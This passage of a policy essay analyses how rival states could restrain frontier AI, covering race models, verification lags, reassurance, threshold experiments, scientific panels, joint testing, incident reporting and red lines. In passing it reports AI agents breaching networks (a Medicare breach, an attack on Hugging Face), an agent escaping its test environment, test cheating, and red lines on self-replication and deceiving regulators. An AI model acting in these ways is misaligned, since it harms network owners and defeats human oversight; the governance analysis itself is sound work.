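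Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful. This probably describes AI better than a race in which only the winner's technology is dangerous, since a state that comes second is unlikely to stop building.

### When rivals can watch and respond

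In these two models, each state chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh let rivals keep adjusting their speed, and they judge transparency more favourably. They ask when companies would voluntarily "pace the frontier", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September 2026. They also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which sets how fast their capabilities grow. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1, as safety research advances. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold.

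Each firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms face no hazard.

The comparison is simplest if both firms start on the threshold and the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. If the firms discount future profits at a rate r, joint pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) times a firm's current annual profit, and joint racing is worth 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is therefore at least as good when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, pacing lowers the firms' annual growth by two percentage points, so they should accept it if racing carries at least a 2% annual risk of losing everything. A 2% annual hazard adds up to an 18% chance of disaster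 over ten years.

If each firm can see the other's capability, this is also the cutoff above which pacing is an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away gains nothing from surprise, because its rival immediately starts racing too and both get the payoff from joint racing. But racing can also be an equilibrium at the same hazard. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, racing remains stable until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, or 5% a year, so the firms are in a trust dilemma between 2% and 5%.

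Faster safety research helps in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoff for pacing falls from 2% to 1%, because the firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold. Pacing is harder to start when firms are already above the threshold, and it gets harder the further capabilities get ahead of safety research. With a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, two equally capable firms would be willing to stop and wait up to about 3.4 years for safety to catch up, but they would do better by racing if it would take longer.

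### Why a lag makes cheating attractive

To allow for hidden internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival observes it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and keeps that lead afterwards. At intermediate hazards, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is below some maximum.

The maximum lag depends on how much each firm gains at the other's expense. The paper's formula gives the following limits for g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 8%, assuming profits grow at 4% a year if both firms race.

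| Annual hazard above the threshold | Mild rivalry (α = 0.10, β = 0.06) | Fierce rivalry (α = 1.00, β = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pacing fails at any lag | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 2.2% | 1.1 years | 25 days |
| 3% | 6.3 years | 4 months |
| 5% | Pacing works at any lag | 10 months |

Mild rivals could tolerate long delays in seeing each other's progress once the hazard was well above the cutoff. Rivals who care mainly about their relative position would need to see it within weeks or months. States competing for military power are probably closer to this second group. The 83-day delay in the Medicare case suggests that a delay of months is realistic.

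Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. For states, the equivalent would be some form of inspection. Fudenberg and Koh's formula probably understates the need for inspection in one respect, because in their model a hidden system brings its developer no benefit until release. A real developer could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which would make secret progress more attractive. On the other hand, a hidden system in their model also causes no danger, whereas an internal system carried out the Medicare breach. A firm that took this danger seriously would have less reason to cheat.

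### Why the models disagree about transparency

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state learns how much it could gain by cutting corners, but it cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a state learns whether its rival has sped up, and it can respond. The same disclosure might therefore be harmful when states have no agreement but useful when they have one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could play a different role in a model where states can make agreements over time.

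The disagreement is greatest when two rivals are equally capable. Discovering that they are equal is more dangerous than discovering that one is ahead if each can choose its level of safety only once. But when they can respond to each other, equality is a good starting point for pacing, because neither has a lead to protect and each can quickly match the other's acceleration.

Two governments would take a risk by publishing detailed comparisons of their capabilities before they had any way to restrain each other, because they might learn only that the race was close. An agreement to limit capabilities only requires knowing whether anyone has crossed the ceiling, and a state could in principle prove that it had stayed below the ceiling without revealing how far below. Whether inspectors can establish this without exposing other secrets is a problem for verification.

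States also have some choice about what to reveal, whereas all three models fix this in advance. A laggard may exaggerate its progress to discourage its rival, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles. A leader may conceal its progress for fear of alarming others. Voluntary disclosures are therefore less reliable than the information in the models.

### What a rival intends to do

A state that knows its rival's exact capability may still fear what the rival would do with it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. Those adversaries might start a preventive war if they expected the United States to use that advantage to threaten their survival.

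In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first decides whether to send a costly signal. The adversary then decides whether to start a war, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. If there is no war, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it reduces the adversary's payoff by more than a war would, and is worth V to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one.

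The United States cannot prove its good intentions by paying a large sum if it has to pay regardless of what it does later. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, because it also gets the chance to exploit its advantage. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive state from paying would therefore also deter a restrained one.

The United States can reassure the adversary by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. The penalty must be at least V, so that even an aggressive state would prefer to keep its word. Both kinds of state then send the signal, and the adversary learns nothing about which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither would exploit the advantage.

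Patell and Guest doubt that the threat of damage to its reputation would be enough to make a state with overwhelming power keep its promises. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states might no longer be able to retaliate. A more concrete option would be for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could still use the chips remotely. But AI might make the United States so rich that it could afford to lose the chips, or so powerful that it could take them back by force.

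Even if the current government would never exploit its advantage, its successor might. In the model, the adversary refrains from war only if the probability of such a successor is at most c, the harm it would suffer in a preventive war, divided by the harm it would suffer if overrun. If being overrun is ten times as bad as a preventive war, it attacks when that probability exceeds 10%.

This seemingly discouraging conclusion assumes the adversary is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. Suppose the adversary instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The combined chance is 12.5%, slightly above the 10% at which the adversary would attack. Reassurance that lowered only the chance of exploitation, to 40%, would bring the combined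 chance down to 10%, just enough to prevent the war.

Patell and Guest focus on how a state would use powerful AI, but reassurance also affects whether states race for it. A state has less to lose by coming second if it doesn't expect a victorious rival to threaten its survival. Armstrong and colleagues call this lower enmity. In their model, with μ at 2 and full information, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

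The result about unconditional costs also applies to governments that join a capability limit. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to sign, because it benefits if its rivals stop. It might also fund an international safety institute if this helped conceal its plans. Signatures and donations are therefore poor evidence of a government's intentions, and an agreement would need penalties that fall only on those who break it.

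### Where the danger begins

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stay level with the safety threshold because they know where it is, but nobody knows where it is for frontier AI. The best evidence on how such uncertainty affects cooperation comes from laboratory experiments about climate change, in which groups try to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold.

If everyone knows where the threshold is, each country can see that a small shortfall in its own effort would cause a catastrophe. Barrett, an economist who developed the theory behind the experiments, describes this as nature enforcing the agreement. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, a small shortfall raises the risk of catastrophe only slightly, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

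Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that players could cooperate when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation broke down when they were unsure where the threshold was. *Game theory suggests current climate negotiations won't avert catastrophe*, in Science News, reports that groups almost always succeeded when they knew they needed 150 chips, but got into serious trouble when the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

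A larger experiment tested how much uncertainty groups could face and still cooperate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

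The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding. They then contributed in private, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range they knew in advance.

Suppose this range is W chips wide. Within it, each additional expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the student who pays for it. The chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying it is worthwhile for that student only if W is below 15.8. It is worthwhile for the group in every version of the experiment, because all ten members benefit from the lower risk. Theory therefore predicts that groups can cooperate when W is below 15.8 and will fail when it is above.

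| Threshold | Width of the range | Results for the ten groups | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

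The results fit the prediction closely. Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20, although the average threshold stayed the same. Narrowing the range from 100 to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, but every group still failed. Better science about the danger point could likewise do little for cooperation until it became precise enough, and then suddenly make a large difference.

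Even so, students usually contributed more than the theory predicted when the range was wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A warning about an AI danger point could therefore encourage some restraint even if nobody knew where that point was, though perhaps not enough.

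### From students to states

The dividing line of 15.8 depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, so the figure itself has no meaning for AI. If the students had stood to lose €100 each, the line would have been about 105, and a self-interested student would have had reason to help the group even with the widest range. Governments that believe AI could destroy their countries might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about the danger point, while those that expect a smaller disaster, or a very large prize, would need to know it much more precisely.

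States also differ from the students in ways that should make cooperation easier. The students were anonymous, contributed once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments deal with each other for decades, can retaliate and have expert advisers. Restraining most frontier AI development would also require agreement among only a few states, fewer than the ten members of each group in the experiment.

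Other differences make cooperation harder for governments. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that each value in it was equally likely. Governments have no such agreed range for AI, and they may interpret the same evidence differently. Such a disagreement can cause a race even when both states fear the same catastrophe, as in the earlier example of two states with different estimates of the risk. The students also all faced the same uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe, so the finding that this uncertainty did little harm is less reassuring for governments.

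AI also differs from the climate game in that one state that goes too far may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are. In the climate game, contributions add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. But states face a similar temptation to take one more small step in both cases, because if the danger point could be almost anywhere, each step adds only a little risk and the state that takes it gets most of the benefit.

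The students had to choose before they learned anything about the threshold, while states can advance gradually and watch what happens. This may not help, because after each harmless step one government may conclude that the danger point must now be close, and another that it was never as near as people feared.

The experiment is a clear warning to governments that hope to negotiate a ceiling and rely on goodwill to keep it. The students could propose a common target and make pledges, but most broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists will never reduce the uncertainty about the climate threshold to near zero. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries must instead create penalties of their own. They cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a successful example.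 A ceiling on AI capabilities would probably need similar penalties, since states that crossed it could tell themselves that the real danger was still some way off.

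## Building a shared account of what AI systems can do

Each student in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also knew that the others had the same information. A government relies on its own advisers, intelligence services and access to companies, and has to guess what its rivals have concluded from theirs.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

In the earlier simplified example of two equal states, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose both governments privately believe that a racer's win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each would then pause if it expected the other to pause. But each wrongly thinks the other puts the risk at only 5%. A state that did put the risk at 5% would race whatever its rival did, so each government expects the other to race and races too, even though they agree about the danger.

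Better spying might not prevent a race. If the United States secretly learned that China took the risk seriously, it would still have to wonder whether China knew that the United States did too. If China didn't know, it would expect the United States to race and would race too, and the United States would have to respond. With common knowledge, neither state has to guess what the other knows. Governments can create it through public events, such as a presentation where each delegation sees the others listening.

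Common knowledge does not have to be perfect, since a state in this example needs only a 38% chance that its rival will pause. But its content matters, because states that openly agreed the risk was 1% would race with more confidence. News of a close race can itself be dangerous, so it is more useful to share knowledge of what AI systems can do and how well people can control them than knowledge of who is ahead.

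Scientific assessments, joint testing by national institutes and notification of incidents can all contribute to this knowledge, but they give governments different things.

| Method | Who supplies the data | Who judges it | What governments receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Researchers and companies, mostly through published work | Independent scientists | A public report, about once a year |
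| Joint testing | National institutes, which run the tests | The same institutes | Shared methods and, potentially, comparable scores |
| Notification of incidents | The developer, the victim or another government | The government that receives the notice | A warning about one event |

### Scientific assessments

The UN panel's job is to summarise the evidence, including what scientists disagree about. Its members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. The United Nations stressed at the launch that members serve in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

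The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI capabilities. The best models' score on a test of PhD-level science rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On a test in which agents must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel also found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

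Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* began with the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UK's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat. It covers general-purpose AI and its risks in more depth than the UN panel, which also covers subjects such as farming, schools and languages. Both groups concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the means of testing and controlling them. Governments should not treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because Bengio helps lead both efforts and the UN panel cites the earlier report for some of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill.

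The panel's co-chairs called their report a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Delegations in Geneva had the same document, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, had reported its contents. The panel's findings are therefore close to common knowledge among governments, but it is unclear whether any government believes them. We can infer little about the Chinese and American governments' views from the agreement of the panel's Chinese and American members, since neither government had to endorse the text.

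The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a different arrangement. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes the comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. A government that has publicly approved a finding, with its rivals watching, will struggle to deny it later. But an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and at the recent pace, the length of the tasks that AI systems can manage would double at least ten times in that period.

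The UN panel publishes every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, partly because no government has to approve its work. Without that approval, however, its reports lack governments' public acceptance, which would do the most to create common knowledge. Governments could perhaps approve a page of key findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists. Even that might be difficult, since approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

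Governments already disagreed about the panel's independence when they negotiated its mandate. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Excluding all such people would remove a possible source of bias, but also some of those who know frontier systems best.

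McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects more broadly that the panel's questions are fundamentally political, because somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk, and that neutral evidence cannot settle them. His argument is persuasive for much of what the panel discusses, such as whether poorer countries should attract private investment in data centres. It applies less to the facts that matter most for a capability limit. Whether a model can find an unknown flaw in an operating system doesn't depend on anyone's politics, although the decision to test for this ability might.

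The United Nations panel's dependence on company data is harder to excuse. Its account of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, draws on Anthropic's own publications and on evidence from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The Mozilla evidence gives outsiders something to check. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to look for them. Such checks are possible only when a company lets others use its model. For unreleased systems, the panel wants independent assessments like those for medicines and aircraft, and notes that some methods would require access to a model's internal workings.

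The General Assembly restricted the panel to civilian matters, so it does not cover military AI. This restriction probably made the panel easier to create, but it also means that rival powers cannot learn from the panel about the systems they are most likely to fear.

### Joint testing

A joint test is narrower than an assessment because it measures what a particular system can do. In 2024, several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models or develop ways to do so. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's mandate and replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" (CADE, *International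 network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*).

In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had developed and published for download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

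The third joint testing exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, examined AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

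Two competent institutes can easily reach different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of five. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten and counts any success will record about 89% if the attempts are independent. The institutes can also differ over which tools the model may use, how long it may run and how to score any cheating. The scoring of cheating mattered a great deal in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

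The AI Security Institute says the third exercise aimed to improve the science of testing agents and develop common best practices. This is useful groundwork, but a capability limit would require a harder exercise, in which several institutes independently test the same frontier model under the same rule and publish how often they agreed on whether it exceeded the limit. Until they do, a government has little basis for trusting another institute's judgment on a borderline case.

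The choice of participants is a bigger weakness. The published lists for both 2025 exercises include nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States. China is outside the network, so neither of the two countries that build almost all frontier systems appears among the testers. The work could still help if they ever needed a common test, because each might accept a method from Singapore or Japan more readily than one its rival had designed.

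Sharing tests can also spread dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions with correct answers, and those answers may be useful to a terrorist. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help other attackers do the same. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. The United Nations panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their tests private for this reason.

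Institutes could reduce the danger by using harmless tasks to agree on testing methods, then applying those methods to their own secret tasks and sharing only the scores. This secrecy would keep know-how from terrorists, but it would also make common knowledge harder to create, because rivals would have to take the scores on trust. China, for example, would have little reason to believe a score that American testers had calculated from secret American questions, especially if it led to a ban on a Chinese model.

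### Notification of incidents

Incidents can show what an AI system does outside a test. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents. These arrangements mainly inform regulators, researchers and the public, so rival states would need to notify each other of incidents.

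In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident releases radiation that could harm them. Countries could still choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had announced the Chernobyl accident only after instruments in Sweden detected the radiation. An AI incident inside a company's own data centre produces nothing that a neighbouring country could detect, so a notification scheme for AI would depend much more on honest reporting.

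Governments would have reasons not to report AI incidents. A state that reported an experimental agent's escape from its test environment would reveal both that it had such an agent and that it couldn't contain it. But silence can be worse if the agent has broken into a foreign network, because the victim may take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could help prevent such a misunderstanding. The United Nations panel argues that incident reporting has to establish who is responsible for an agent's actions and who had operational control of it.

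Incident reports are a poor measure of capability, though. A sharp rise in their number could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous or that companies have started looking harder. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. A country whose companies never did this would report fewer incidents and might look safer than it was.

### When experts disagree by decades

Even with complete data on today's systems, governments would have to guess what the next ones could do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been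 close, and much of the 69-year gap probably came from how the questions were asked.

In a similar survey a year earlier, the first of these dates was 2060. The 2023 forecasts are now old too, and AI has since progressed faster than many experts expected. The UN panel cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard significantly earlier than many had predicted.

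Experts also disagree about what AI will do to the economy. The United Nations panel cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold. In one large survey, most of the disagreement persisted even when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology, so better measurement of AI systems would do little to settle this dispute.

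States could agree now on what they would do if a model showed a particular ability, without agreeing on when that will happen. This would address the reasonable objection that a country should not risk giving up large benefits because of forecasts that move by decades when somebody rewords the question. A government that expected the ability in 2028 and one that expected it in 2060 could both sign, and the more sceptical one would, by its own estimate, give up nothing for decades, though it might object to paying for inspections in the meantime. The agreement would rely more on testing and less on forecasting, so it would fail if testers could not recognise the ability when it arrived.

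### How a theory of deterrence became a treaty

Rival governments have sometimes based agreements on expert theories they could not test. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that both countries would be safer if neither could protect its cities. In this theory, a country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might strike first and survive the retaliation. The rival would therefore build more missiles to overwhelm the defence, and in a crisis it might fire early for fear of losing its chance to respond.

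In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traces the treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge and a policy goal. Since there had been no nuclear war to learn from, leaders' expectations of one depended on the experts' theories and models. Governments trying to imagine a loss of control over AI are in much the same position.

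The community brought together strategists from places such as RAND, many of them economists, and physicists who had advised the military. One of the physicists' allies in government was Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the staff of an official study of American defences in 1957. The study convinced him that it was not really feasible to protect the American people in a global nuclear war, whatever the country spent. He also sat on the president's committee of science advisers, so he was well placed to pass this view on.

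Adler describes these experts as several factions that disagreed on some things but shared common ground against intellectual and political rivals, including strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. In his account, the American government chose the experts' ideas over those of their rivals and made them the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the treaty.

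Persuasion took a long time. Adler quotes the observation that in early talks Western experts often expected to convince their Eastern counterparts "by logical argument". In 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it, insisting that defending one's people was moral. Five years later, Kosygin's government accepted a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

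*The purposes of arms control* (2018) gives a different explanation of the ABM Treaty's success. Scholars disagree about what causes wars, and so about whether arms control should reduce weapons, make deterrence more stable or secure an advantage over the rival. Without a consensus, successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and the ABM Treaty's supporters advanced all three. On this reading, people who never accepted the theory of deterrence could still have had good reasons to back the treaty.

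Adler presents his argument as a challenge to structural realists, who explain states' behaviour mainly by the distribution of power among them. A realist could reply that the Soviet Union signed because it feared the Americans would build the better defence, an explanation that requires no shared theory. Protests in American cities against missile defences may also have made the subject a higher priority in Washington.

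Both governments added thousands of warheads in the decade after 1972, which gives the critics some support. If the two had built missiles mainly to overwhelm each other's defences, limiting those defences should have slowed the buildup. Adler's account therefore seems better at explaining where the treaty's ideas came from than why Moscow accepted them.

### Whether shared facts produce shared policy

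Even complete agreement on the facts would not guarantee a common policy. In the simplified example, two states could agree that a racer's win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and still choose differently. A state that considers a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good will pause as long as its rival does, while one that considers it only one and a half times as bad will race. A scientific panel could not resolve this difference, because it comes from what the states value.

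Close ties between experts can't substitute for political support either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines the scientists and strategists who supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of the programmes showed promise but faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

But states may agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, as the critics of Adler's account suggest they did in 1972. One government might support a ceiling on AI capabilities because it fears loss of control, another because it fears terrorists with biological weapons, and a third because it expects to lose an AI race. They would need to agree on much less than a full theory of AI risk, perhaps only on how to tell whether a system has crossed the ceiling.

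An agreement of this kind can fail when one party's reasons for accepting it change. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after deciding it needed defences against missiles from smaller hostile states. The treaty had lasted 30 years by then. It was signed 15 years after Wiesner's study, and governments negotiating over AI are unlikely to have that long to persuade each other. Looking for a limit that they can accept for different reasons is therefore more attractive.

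## Choosing what to limit when the danger point is unknown

States have to limit something that people can observe, because nobody could tell whether a given system complied with a rule to stay below an unknown danger point. They could restrict how people use AI systems, how the systems behave, what the systems can do in tests, how much compute goes into training them, or what research people do to improve them.

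| What states limit | Example of a prohibition | What someone must measure | How the limit fails if the danger begins earlier than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons | What operators do with their systems | People lose control of a system during a permitted use |
| Behaviour | An AI system copying itself without approval | What systems do in tests and in operation | The first clear violation may be the catastrophe |
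| Tested capabilities | Building a system that can do a week's coding work alone | The best performance a system can achieve | The dangerous system exists before anyone tests it |
| Training compute | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | The calculations that chips perform | A permitted training run produces a dangerous system |
| Research | Work on more efficient training methods | What researchers study and share | Someone has already published the dangerous method |

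Limits on uses and behaviour usually leave developers free to build more capable systems. The other three limit capabilities, either directly through tests or indirectly by restricting what developers need to make progress.

### Red lines on uses and behaviour

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people supported it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

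Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In late November, with about five weeks left, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

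The organisers of the Global Call don't endorse any particular red line, but they give examples. Some would rule out certain uses of AI, such as giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill people without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. Others concern how AI systems behave, and would rule out building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

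Some of these "behaviours" are really capabilities. A rule against building systems that *can* replicate themselves covers a system that has never tried. The same mixture appears in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that includes senior Chinese and American scientists. The participants proposed five red lines:

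- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
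- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The wording makes a large practical difference. A developer could satisfy a rule on behaviour by training a model to refuse to attack computer networks, but the IDAIS rule on cyberattacks would still prohibit that model if it were able to attack them. The other four rules depend on the rule on deception, because regulators can't enforce any of them on a system that reliably hides what it can do.

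Several of these lines are also too vague to test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives power-seeking as an example. A system might seek more computing power only to finish a harmless job. The article recommends defining one boundary below which behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a hard case for the IDAIS rule on cyberattacks, because the statement does not define how large a loss counts as serious.

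The great advantage of red lines on uses is that states can often agree on them without knowing where the danger point is. Handing a nuclear arsenal to a machine is reckless however capable the machine is, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But some uses can be hard to ban even when they are easy to describe. In November 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva, countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, with no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, both among the leading developers of such weapons.

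Rules on use also offer little protection against loss of control, since a list of permitted uses doesn't restrain a system that people can no longer control. Rules on behaviour address this danger more directly, but testers would have trouble showing that a system never breaks them. Suppose they run a system 1,000 times and it never copies itself. If the tests resemble ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that it copies itself in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. At that rate, a billion runs could still include three million violations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests. Runs on this scale are realistic, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching through billions of them. These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that nobody is deliberately trying to make the system misbehave.

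### Limits on tested capabilities

The boldest public demand for a capability limit is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition with the same text. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

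As a legal rule, however, the statement leaves out the most difficult part, which is determining whether the model a company plans to train next month is forbidden. Nobody can test for superintelligence without first building something close to it, and a test that found it might come too late.

A workable limit would therefore have to cover lesser abilities that testers can measure, such as the length of task a system can complete alone. Even then, testing would normally happen after training, when the system already exists. To prevent developers from building a system above the limit, states would have to stop them before they train it.

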